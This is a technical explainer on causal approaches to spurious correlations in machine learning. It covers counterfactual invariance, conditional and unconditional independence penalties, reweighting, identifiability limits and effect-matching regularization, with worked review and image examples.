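# Causal methods for reducing a model's reliance on spurious features, and the evidence they need before deployment

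## What makes a feature spurious, and what does causality add?

A machine learning model learns from examples and will use any pattern that helps it predict the answer, including patterns with no real bearing on it. A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) recount a well-known case in which a model built to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to find a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position and the rate of disease both varied by hospital. Causal methods use knowledge or estimates of how the data arose to decide which features a model should ignore and how strongly training should discourage their use.

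The label is the answer the model should give, and a feature is any property of the input that might help to predict it. A core feature determines the label or is a stable sign of it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) provides the running example, in which a shop wants to predict from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it "helpful". One feature of the text is its sentiment, meaning whether it praises the product or complains about it. Another is how much useful detail it gives. Detail is plausibly a core feature. Sentiment is a more doubtful one, yet changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the model's prediction.

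### Why ordinary training rewards any predictive feature

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training examples, (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for example i and yᵢ is the label. This sum does not depend on why a feature predicts the label. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that a model will favour a strongly correlated spurious feature when it is also the easier one to learn. Sentiment is probably easier to learn, because a handful of adjectives is enough to identify it.

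Suppose the shop trains a model on 1,000 reviews. In 90% of them, sentiment agrees with the label, meaning that praise is labeled helpful or a complaint is labeled unhelpful. The shop then uses the model on a new range of products, where the correlation is reversed.

| Group of reviews | Number in training | Number after the reversal | Prediction from sentiment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, helpful | 450 | 50 | right |
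| Complaint, unhelpful | 450 | 50 | right |
| Complaint, helpful | 50 | 450 | wrong |
| Praise, unhelpful | 50 | 450 | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% | |

If detail agrees with the label in 75% of reviews both before and after the reversal, and is independent of sentiment given the label, a model that uses detail alone scores 75% in both cases. Ordinary training will not choose that model, or one that compromises between the two features. In the training data, sentiment has 9 to 1 odds of matching the label and detail has only 3 to 1, so the most accurate rule always follows sentiment, even when the two conflict.

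In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an image dataset with this structure. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and labelled them by shape, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random so that a model using shape alone could be at most 75% accurate. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A model trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in training but 17.1% accurate on the test set. A model trained the same way on greyscale images, without colour to rely on, was 73.0% accurate on the test set.

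A complete reversal is artificial, but milder distribution shifts (differences between the training data and the data a model is used on) also reduce accuracy. Veitch and colleagues fixed the agreement between sentiment and helpfulness at 30% in a training set of real Amazon reviews. The ordinary model's accuracy fell as they raised the agreement in the test data, and at 80% agreement it was worse than chance.

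Average accuracy on data like the training data hides a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy exposes it by dividing the cases by label and spurious feature, as in the table's rows, and reporting the accuracy for the group where the model does worst. The sentiment model averages 90% in training but misjudges every helpful complaint, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The detail model gets 75% in each group. Calculating worst-group accuracy here requires someone to have recorded the sentiment of each review.

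### Where the correlation comes from

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Veitch and colleagues describe several very different graphs that can produce the same 90% agreement.

A review's sentiment can be correlated with its helpfulness label because of confounding. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote a review helpful, so product type influences both sentiment and label. Selection can also create a correlation, through which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a film collection includes only titles with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many while most romantic comedies do. Horror will then be associated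 with high scores in the collection, even if the genre doesn't raise anyone's opinion of a film. Sentiment may also affect helpfulness causally, since an enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review that readers therefore find more useful.

The causal direction between input and label also matters. Readers vote a review "helpful" after reading it, so the text influences the label, and predicting the label from the text is prediction in the causal direction. With a star rating, the reviewer has an opinion and writes the text to explain it, so predicting the rating from the text runs in the anti-causal direction, from effect to cause. The direction is not always clear. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a sentiment label might be what the writer had in mind, and so a cause of the text, or what an annotator concluded from reading it, and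 so an effect.

A causal graph, unlike a table of correlations, distinguishes between observing a variable and setting it. In an invented example, half the reviews are of books, and 80% of these are praise and 80% are helpful. The other half are of clothes, and 20% of these are praise and 20% are helpful. Within each product type, sentiment has no bearing on helpfulness. Across all the reviews, 68% of the praise is helpful but only 32% of the complaints are. If someone could set every review to praise, or every review to complaint, the products would stay the same and half the reviews would be helpful either way. In the usual notation, P(helpful | praise) is 0.68 and P(helpful | do(praise)) is 0.50.

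The causal effect of a feature is the average change in the label if the feature were set to a different value and everything downstream of it changed in response. Here the effect is zero, although the observed gap is 36 points. If enthusiasm led to more detailed reviews, the effect would be above zero and part of the correlation would be causal.

The same idea applies to single cases. A counterfactual example is an input as it would have been had one feature been different. Such examples can't be observed, so researchers approximate them; Veitch and colleagues swapped adjectives between a list of positive words and a list of negative ones. The change in a model's prediction between the two versions measures the model's reliance on the feature. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, distinguishes this reliance from correlation in the data, because a trained model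 may exploit only some of the correlated attributes available to it. Not all reliance is harmful. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, acknowledges that people use context too, and treats a feature as a problem when it is enough on its own to trigger a prediction in the object's absence.

To reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature, a developer can add a penalty to the training objective, which becomes average loss + λ × penalty. The penalty grows with the unwanted behaviour, and the developer sets its strength, λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. One possible target is counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction stays the same when only the spurious feature changes.

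### Three meanings of "spurious"

Machine learning papers use "spurious" in several senses. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12, or 4%, defined the word causally. Of the papers, 44% called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because it is harmful and 18% because it is unlike what a human would use. Some papers gave several of these reasons. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no unified formal definition.

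Most uses of "spurious" have one of three meanings. In the older statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if it is non-causal, meaning that two variables go together although neither influences the other. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it is unstable, meaning that they do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Veitch and colleagues informally introduce the term to mean an unwanted dependence, where a model relies on something an analyst thinks should not matter. Objections about relevance, harm and human-likeness fall under this third meaning.

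One feature is often all of these. Eisenstein argues that we should expect this overlap, because frequencies, such as how often pizza reviewers are pleased, vary between settings far more readily than the meanings of words do. But the overlap is not guaranteed. Bell and Wang observe that tides and the brightness of the night correlate because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, yet the relation is stable, and a tide predictor could use it. In toxicity detection, by contrast, they describe a correlation that is stable but unwanted. Some minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so mentions of them correlate with toxic text, and a model that uses this correlation will flag innocent uses of words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

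Eisenstein's paper draws the sharpest distinction between statistical and causal tests for spurious features. It responds to *Competency Problems* (2021), by Matt Gardner and colleagues, which proposes that in language understanding every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious. On that view, no single word should carry information about the label, because context can always overturn it. Eisenstein contrasts this purely statistical test, informativeness, with invariance, meaning that the label would stay the same if someone set the feature to another value.

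His toy sentences have three parts: a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If pizza and sushi appear equally often, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly pizza goes with positive sentiment, then the share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2. That share is 90% at α = 0.8 and 10% at α = −0.8, which is the reversal in the table above. The food word helps predict the label, but the label is invariant to it, meaning that replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given sentence never changes its sentiment.

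Suppose sentences have four equally common endings. "Is delicious" and "isn't disappointing" are positive, while "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" are negative. Each verb and each adjective occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences, so none of them predicts the sentiment on its own. But changing either the verb or the adjective flips the sentiment. A search for words correlated with the label would therefore miss both features that determine it and select "pizza".

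This balance is also fragile, since any other mix of negated and plain sentences makes the verb or the adjective informative again. Nearly every word in real language will therefore correlate with the label, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of a problem. Forcing the balance does not fix the statistical definition either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would prevent this, but it would also leave the model nothing to learn.

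A feature's causal role does not always determine whether it is spurious. In Eisenstein's toy language, the negated verb and the adjective have the same causal role, yet researchers have long treated negation as a shortcut and adjectives as legitimate evidence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) addresses this with two counterfactual probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so even an ideal reader must use it, and a model goes wrong only when it uses the word while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

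### Why data from one source is not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, even a very large dataset is not enough to identify which of its features are spurious. Their counterexample, adapted here to reviews, has two possible worlds, each with two equally large sources of data, such as two websites. The figures show how often each feature agrees with the "helpful" label.

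| World and feature | Website 1 | Website 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detail (core) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A: sentiment (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B: detail (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B: sentiment (core) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Once the websites are pooled, the two worlds match completely, not just in the last column. In both, the two features agree with the label together in 63.75% of reviews, only detail agrees in 11.25%, only sentiment agrees in 21.25%, and neither agrees in 3.75%. Collecting more reviews would only make the estimates of these four numbers more precise. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for pooled data of this kind, there is always another process with different core features that would generate the same distribution.

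They also ran the experiment, with digit shape in place of detail and colour in place of sentiment. Ordinary training scored about 86% on the training data in both worlds. When the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored 14.5% where shape was the core feature and 80.1% where colour was. EIIL, a method designed to infer the sources from pooled data, scored 67.2% in the first world and 17.8% in the second, because its built-in assumption about which feature was spurious suited only the first. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which uses the known source of each image, scored 66.4% in the first world and 84.7% in the second.

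One remedy is therefore to keep the sources separate, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling data from different origins together. But the sources must differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows for a linear model that if this relationship is the same in every source, no amount of data will identify the core features. A few dissimilar sources can be more useful than many similar ones. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, making the sources more diverse raised the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%.

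The other remedy is to bring in knowledge from outside the data. Veitch and colleagues use data from a single source, but their method requires an analyst to name the suspect feature, record it or a proxy for it, and supply the causal graph. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge, and Lin and colleagues' example of two worlds supports this claim for pooled data. A causal method can therefore be no better than its graph, and data that could not settle which features are spurious will not always reveal an error in the graph.

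## How does a causal graph decide what a model is penalised for?

To stop a model relying on sentiment, a developer could train it on pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment and penalise any gap between the two predictions. Such pairs are rarely available, but Veitch and colleagues found a way to do without them. If a model's predictions don't depend on sentiment, they must satisfy a certain statistical independence condition in ordinary data, and a developer can measure and penalise departures from it. The causal graph determines which condition to require.

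### From invariance to independence

Write X for the input, Y for the label, Z for the spurious feature and f(X) for the model's prediction. X(z) is the counterfactual example in which Z has the value z. A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

with exceptions only of probability zero. The definition applies to each case separately. Suppose that turning praise into complaint raises a model's score for half the reviews and lowers it for the other half. That model is not invariant, even if its average score stays the same.

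Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to their causal links to the label and the spurious feature, because a text has too many properties to graph individually. The table shows this division for two tasks: predicting helpful votes, where sentiment is the spurious feature, and predicting a film's star rating from a review, where genre is the spurious feature.

| Part of the text | Helpful votes (text influences label) | Film ratings (label influences text) |
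|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the spurious feature | The sizes and materials a reviewer mentions | "I would watch it again" |
| Affected by the spurious feature, with no causal link to the label | "Great" in place of "bad" | "Haunted house" |
| Linked to both | Extra detail that an enthusiastic reviewer adds | "Adam Sandler", if he appears in good comedies and in bad films of other genres |

The developer need not locate these parts in the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its prediction depends only on the part that Z does not affect. Any independence that the graph implies between that part and Z must therefore also hold between the model's predictions and Z.

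Suppose that product type influences both a review's sentiment and its helpful votes. The part of the text that sentiment does not affect also influences the votes, but has no other connection to sentiment. Two variables connected only through a common effect are independent unless cases are selected by that effect. An invariant model must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z, meaning that its predictions have the same distribution for praise and for complaints. This independence fails among helpful reviews. A helpful review with little detail probably got its votes for some other reason, such as being about a book, and book reviews are mostly praise.

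With film ratings, the rating influences the text and is correlated with genre. The part of the text that genre does not affect therefore carries some information about genre, but only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, it carries none. An invariant model must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning that its predictions have the same distribution across genres for any given true rating.

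The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y also applies to helpful votes if the correlation comes from selection without confounding and is "purely spurious", meaning that the part of the text unaffected by Z, together with Z itself, contains all the information the text gives about the label.

### The penalty, and a worked example

To measure departures from independence, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

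MMD(P, Q) = the largest value, over functions ω in a class Ω, of (average of ω under P − average of ω under Q).

If Ω is rich enough, the discrepancy is zero only when P and Q are identical. In practice a program estimates its square from samples, using a similarity score that falls as two predictions move apart. It adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. For a label and a feature with two values each, the two penalties are:

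- Unconditional: MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))
- Conditional: MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=0), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=1), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=1))

The developer adds one of them to the training loss and recomputes it on each batch. Once deployed, the model can make predictions without a record of Z.

The choice of what to penalise matters a lot. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the feature is whether the film is a romantic comedy. Half the reviews are of romantic comedies, 70% of them positive, and half are of horror films, 30% of them positive. The reviewer's opinion is always clear from the text, whatever the genre. A classifier that relies only on that opinion is perfectly accurate and invariant to genre, but it still labels 70% of the romantic comedy reviews positive and 30% of the horror reviews, because those are the true rates.

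The same figures can arise with helpful votes on reviews. Suppose half the reviews are of books and all of them are praise, while the other half are of clothes and all of them are complaints. Half of the reviews in each group are detailed. A review has a 10% chance of getting a helpful vote, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. Again, the positive outcome (a helpful vote) occurs in 70% of cases with the feature (praise) and 30% of cases without it. A model that predicts votes only from whether a review is detailed is invariant to sentiment.

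For yes-or-no predictions, and functions with values between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is simply the difference between two rates.

| Share predicted positive, with / without the feature | Film ratings, perfect classifier | Helpful votes, detail-only model |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% |
| Truly positive cases | 100% / 100% | 64% / 83% |
| Truly negative cases | 0% / 0% | 17% / 36% |
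| Unconditional penalty | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional penalty | 0 | 0.38 |

The unconditional penalty is above zero for the perfect film classifier. A model can bring it to zero only by predicting "positive" equally often for both genres, which limits its accuracy to at most 80%. With helpful votes, the conditional penalty is above zero for the invariant model. A developer cannot tell from the 70% and 30% figures which case applies.

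### Tests of matching and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues compared the penalties on BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier. They began with a feature they could edit perfectly, a suffix added to the words "and" and "the". They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first 20 tokens of each, and labelled them by whether the reviewer gave four or five stars. For each review, they flipped a coin to choose between the suffixes "xxxxx" and "yyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that suffix and label agreed in only 30% of them, which left 13,315 for training.

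The star rating influences the text here, so the conditional penalty matches the causal graph. Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual example. The swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the unconditional penalty. A strong enough unconditional penalty also made predictions stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy, as expected from the worked example. Agreement of 30% in balanced data gives the same 70/30 split as in that example, so full unconditional independence would cap accuracy at 80%.

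For a more natural test, the researchers used star ratings as a proxy for sentiment and set up one task in each causal direction. In the causal task, the label was whether a review's helpful votes passed a threshold. In the anti-causal task, it was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", which influences what reviewers write. They measured how much swapping adjectives changed the predicted probabilities.

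The matching penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. In the clothing task, the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to them. The film example suggests that this happens because, if the true rates differ between two groups, a model can equalise its predictions only by using the spurious feature to treat the groups differently. The matching penalties also kept accuracy higher when the correlation changed, but slightly lowered it on data like the training data.

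Swapping adjectives alters only one aspect of sentiment. In the causal task, the researchers created the correlation themselves by setting different vote thresholds for high-star and low-star reviews, so the experiment shows only that the penalty works when the graph is right by construction.

The third dataset, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences with a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs are much more often contradictions when the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the task is anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the unconditional penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training. When λ was too high, the model gave every pair the same label, which satisfies every independence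 condition but reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

The way a developer measures dependence matters as well as the graph. In *DISCO*, Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025) repeated the MNLI test with a smaller model and found that the conditional MMD penalty raised worst-group accuracy only from 61.6% to 62.7%. Their own penalty reached 76.0%. It targets the same independence given the label but measures dependence with distance correlation, which compares the distances between pairs of predictions with the distances between the corresponding feature values. It also handles continuous labels and features, as does the measure in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022).

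Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single independence condition is valid for every kind of link between a spurious feature and a label. One of their tests used photographs of toys in which lighting was correlated with the toy's category. The training sources also contained different sets of toys, so the graph required independence from lighting with both the label and the source held fixed.

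| What the penalty holds fixed | Accuracy on an unseen source |
|---|---|
| Label and source (correct) | 85.4% |
| Label only | 79.7% |
| Source only | 76.2% |
| Nothing | 72.7% |

Ordinary training scored 65.5%, so even the wrong penalties helped in this test. But Kaur and colleagues chose settings such as λ using validation data that resembled the test data. With an incorrect condition, accuracy fell below 40% as λ rose. A developer without such validation data would have had no warning of this drop.

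### Weighting the data first

The conditional penalty divides each batch by label as well as by feature, which can leave very few cases to compare. A batch of 16 in which 10% of cases are positive has about two positive cases. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which is more than many developers of large models can run.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid the division. They assume the anti-causal graph and an auxiliary label for the spurious feature, such as a note of the background in each photograph, which the model needs only in training. They give each example the weight

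u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

which makes the label and the feature independent in the weighted data. They then apply the unconditional penalty, also weighted. In 1,000 of the film reviews above, each of the 350 positive romantic comedy reviews gets a weight of 0.71 and each of the 150 positive horror reviews gets 1.67. All four combinations of label and genre then count as 250 cases. The perfect classifier now predicts "positive" for half of each genre, and its penalty is zero.

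Weighting alone would remove the reliance if data were unlimited, but with limited data a few heavily weighted examples have a large influence and make the results unstable. The penalty reduces this instability. Makar and colleagues also claim that the penalty lets a model learn from fewer examples even when the feature and the label are uncorrelated in training. The best invariant model satisfies the independence condition in the weighted data, so imposing the condition rules out many wrong models but keeps this one.

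They support this claim with a proof about linear models. It concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. The lower it is, the tighter the guarantee that performance in training will carry over to new data. If the usual L2 penalty limits the size of the model's weights to A, the complexity is at most

A √(B∥² + B⊥²) / √n,

where n is the number of examples. B⊥ is the largest extent of the inputs along the direction in which the average input changes with the spurious feature, and B∥ is the largest extent in the other directions. Reducing the discrepancy to zero removes B⊥ and leaves A B∥ / √n. If the background of a photograph varies twice as much as the bird in front of it, so that B⊥ = 2B∥, the penalised model has the same bound as an unpenalised one with five times the data. These are upper limits for linear models, so the factor of five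 is not a forecast for a neural network.

The experiments only partly support the claim. Makar and colleagues pasted pictures of gulls and warblers onto land and water backgrounds and trained networks to tell the birds apart. When bird and background were uncorrelated in training, the penalised networks still did better than the others on average over 20 runs. That advantage disappeared when they included backgrounds that were hard to recognise, such as small ponds reflecting trees. This fits the theory, which predicts the largest gains for features that are easy to notice.

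They also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. In the shifted test data, sex and pneumonia were uncorrelated. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over five runs. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | Shifted test data | Data like the training data |
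|---|---|---|
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Unconditional penalty, no weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary training with an L2 penalty | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The combination did best under the shift, but its 0.13 lead over the ordinary model probably overstates the benefit of removing the reliance. The ordinary model scored only 0.71 even without a shift, where a shortcut should have helped it. The comparison with weighting alone, where adding the penalty raised the score by 0.06, is more informative.

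### What the guarantee under distribution shift requires

Veitch and colleagues also proved that the invariant model with the lowest error in training has the lowest error of any invariant model in certain new settings. These settings have the same causal graph and the same overall share of each label as the training data, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or the rule for selection. For example, books may be rare in training and common when the model is used.

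In the anti-causal graph, this needs no further assumption. In the causal direction, the correlation must be purely spurious, and the theorem does not cover confounding and selection together. With confounding, the confounder's influence on the label must also add to that of the unaffected text without altering it. Suppose detail made book reviews more helpful but made no difference to clothing reviews. The relationship between detail and helpfulness would then change with the mix of products, and a model trained on the old mix would have learned the wrong relationship for the new one.

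The theorem compares invariant models only with one another, and a model that isn't invariant may do better in every setting. In one of the paper's examples, the input is a single signal that appears only when the label and the feature are both positive. Whenever the signal appears, the label is certain to be positive, but an invariant model has to ignore the signal because it also depends on the feature. For the invariant model to have the best worst-case performance of all models, the correlation must be purely spurious and each value of the feature must occur with more than one label.

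### Why a penalty of zero does not prove invariance

Both independence conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance, but neither is sufficient. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. First, independence describes the distribution of predictions across many cases, so it can hold even if changing the feature would change the prediction in a particular case. Second, independence can hold by accident if the graph omits a common cause of the feature and the input, or if some values of the feature never occur in training.

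A model might predict "helpful" for praise of boots and complaints about sandals, and "unhelpful" otherwise. If boots and sandals are equally common within praise and within complaints, the model predicts "helpful" for half of the praise and half of the complaints. The unconditional penalty is then zero, even though changing any review's sentiment reverses the prediction.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this problem is general. They take a binary feature and a binary outcome that is independent of it, and work out every causal model that would produce the same data. If the outcome is positive half the time, changing the feature could leave the outcome the same in anywhere from none to all of the cases. They prove that for yes-or-no classifiers, no set of independence conditions limits how much the classifier still relies on the feature. Other facts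 may limit it. By their formula, if only 10% of outcomes are positive whatever the feature's value, changing the feature can reverse at most 20% of all outcomes.

A second result gives reason to doubt that useful invariant models exist. Fawkes and Evans prove that when all the variables are discrete, the only invariant predictors in almost every causal model are those that use nothing downstream of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is a reviewer's mood and it affects every sentence of the review, an invariant predictor can use none of the text and must make the same prediction for every review.

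These theorems limit what a developer can conclude from observed data. They do not show that training usually produces models like the one for boots and sandals. That model's rule would rarely help to predict the label, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. In the suffix experiment, the matching penalty did reduce actual reliance, but the researchers knew this only because they could edit the reviews and count the changed predictions. They could not have learned it from the value of the penalty.

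Fairness researchers have had a similar dispute, where Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race instead of a spurious feature. In their terms, f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalised odds, and counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that for any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor unfair to individuals. Fawkes and Evans' results support Silva on this point. Veitch and colleagues' theorem also counts against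 Rosenblatt and Witter's first claim, because in the anti-causal graph counterfactual fairness implies equalised odds instead of demographic parity.

One response is to require a weaker property. Kavak and colleagues define causal stability, which requires that the spurious features contribute nothing to the statistical relationship between the true label and the prediction. They prove that in the anti-causal graph, independence given the label is enough for causal stability if the developer has recorded every variable that creates a non-causal link between input and label. They checked this on computer-generated shapes, for which they could produce true counterfactual examples. A model penalised for both spurious features hardly reacted to changes in either, while a model penalised for only one still relied somewhat on spurious features.

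Another response is to enforce invariance when the model is used. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) rewrite each input for every value of the spurious feature and average the language model's predictions across these versions. If the rewriting changes nothing else, and the weights in the average do not depend on the feature's original value, the averaged prediction is guaranteed not to change with the spurious feature.

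The anti-causal graph implies that the feature shifts the log-odds of a well-trained model's prediction by the same amount, log(P(z | Y=1) / P(z | Y=0)), in every case. For the film reviews, "romantic comedy" adds log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Averaging with fixed weights therefore ranks cases in the same order as the best invariant model, although the probabilities may be wrong.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open-weight language models to grade solutions to maths problems, using data in which the user's stated opinion of the solution strongly predicted the correct grade. When they reversed that relationship in the test data, the average AUROC was 0.06 without the correction and 0.73 with it. The edits in this task were exact because the opinion was a fixed sentence at the end of the input. In a second task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and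 another language model rewrote the biographies to change each person's gender. The correction raised AUROC from 0.27 to 0.93 in that task.

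## How can a penalty be matched to each feature's estimated causal effect?

Veitch and colleagues' penalties require an analyst to name the spurious feature in advance, and are designed to remove all reliance on it. Often an analyst has only a list of recorded attributes and doesn't know which are spurious, and some of them may affect the label slightly. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) proposes a method for this situation, AutoACER. It first estimates how much each attribute affects the label, then trains the model so that the attribute affects the prediction by the same amount. For example, an attribute with an estimated effect of 0.3 should keep an influence of 0.3 on the prediction, and one with an estimated effect of zero should have none.

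### Estimating the effect

For an attribute a and a label Y that each take the values 0 and 1, the effect is

TE = P(Y=1 | do(a=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(a=0)),

which lies between −1 and 1. As with Veitch and colleagues' penalties, the developer needs a record of the attributes only in training.

The simpler of the paper's two estimators trains a model g(X, a) to predict the label from the input and the attribute, then averages g(X, 1) − g(X, 0) over the data. This removes confounding only if X contains whatever influences both the attribute and the label. In the invented reviews of books and clothes, comparing praise with complaints within each product type gives the true effect of zero. If nobody had recorded the product type and the text did not reveal it, the estimator would return the raw gap of 0.36.

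Text makes such comparisons difficult because the rest of a review often reveals whether the attribute is present. A standard correction weights each case by one over the probability of its attribute value given the rest of the text. A complaint would count as 100 cases if the rest of its text implied only a 1% chance that it was a complaint, and a few such cases can dominate the result. The second estimator, Riesz, avoids this division by training one neural network to predict the label and learn suitable weights directly.

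In *CausalSent*, Frees and Pollack (2025) tested a similar estimator by planting the word "artichoke" in film reviews and flipping labels to give it a known effect. When the true effect was 0.5, the average estimate was 0.465 with a linear output layer but 0.030 with a more complex one. On the original reviews, they estimated that the word "love" raises the probability of a positive label by 2.9 percentage points, although the raw gap is 18.4 points. A small effect is plausible, since many of the uses they inspected were about something other than the film, such as a character falling in love. On online comments, the same set-up produced estimates with the right direction and relative size, but they were 1.5 to 3 times too large.

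### When the data determine the effect

Even unlimited data do not always determine an effect. Kumar and colleagues prove that they do in two kinds of causal graph. In one, the label depends only on the input, as when annotators read a comment and judge whether it is toxic. A developer who can produce inputs with the attribute set to either value can then calculate

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(Y | X) P(X | do(a)), summed over inputs X.

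Hidden influences on the attribute do not bias the estimated effect in this case, because they affect the label only through the text that the annotator reads. In the other graph, attributes such as an image's colour may influence the label directly, but the dataset records every attribute that does so, so adjusting for the other recorded attributes gives each attribute's effect. Neither result applies if a hidden variable influences both an attribute and the label directly.

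The method also has no guarantee for anti-causal data. Editing a review cannot change the star rating behind it, so every feature of the text has a true effect of zero, even features that reliably predict the rating. A model matched to these effects would ignore the text. The conditional independence penalty suits such data better.

A feature's average effect can also be near zero when its effect on individual examples is strong. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the label depends on the combination of an image's digit and its colour. Changing the colour always flips the label, but in opposite directions for the two digits, so the average effect is about zero. Matching that average would suppress colour, which is a core feature in this dataset. The researchers concentrated on regularising spurious attributes, so their results do not show how the method would treat colour.

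### Matching the prediction to the estimate

In the second stage, AutoACER minimises the average over the training data of

task loss + R × Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x′ᵢ) − TEᵢ)²,

where x′ᵢ is the counterfactual example with attribute i changed, TEᵢ is that attribute's estimated effect and R is the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues first round each estimate to a value on a short list, so that 0.03 becomes zero. The loss depends on counterfactual examples, so errors in those examples affect it too.

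If the estimated effect is wrong, this penalty can favour a model that relies on a spurious attribute. Suppose the attribute's effect is estimated at 0.25 when its true effect is zero. A model that ignores the attribute has a penalty of 0.25², or 0.0625, while a model whose prediction rises by 0.40 when the attribute is present has a penalty of only (0.40 − 0.25)², or 0.0225.

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem concerns a different penalty, which has no target value to get wrong. They assume that a frozen encoder, a network that training leaves unchanged, turns each input into a list of numbers. They also assume that the list is disentangled, meaning that each attribute has its own separate block of numbers. A linear classifier then puts weights wᵢ on each block, and the penalty is

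Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ / |TEᵢ|,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the overall size of the weights on attribute i. The smaller an attribute's estimated effect, the more its weights cost.

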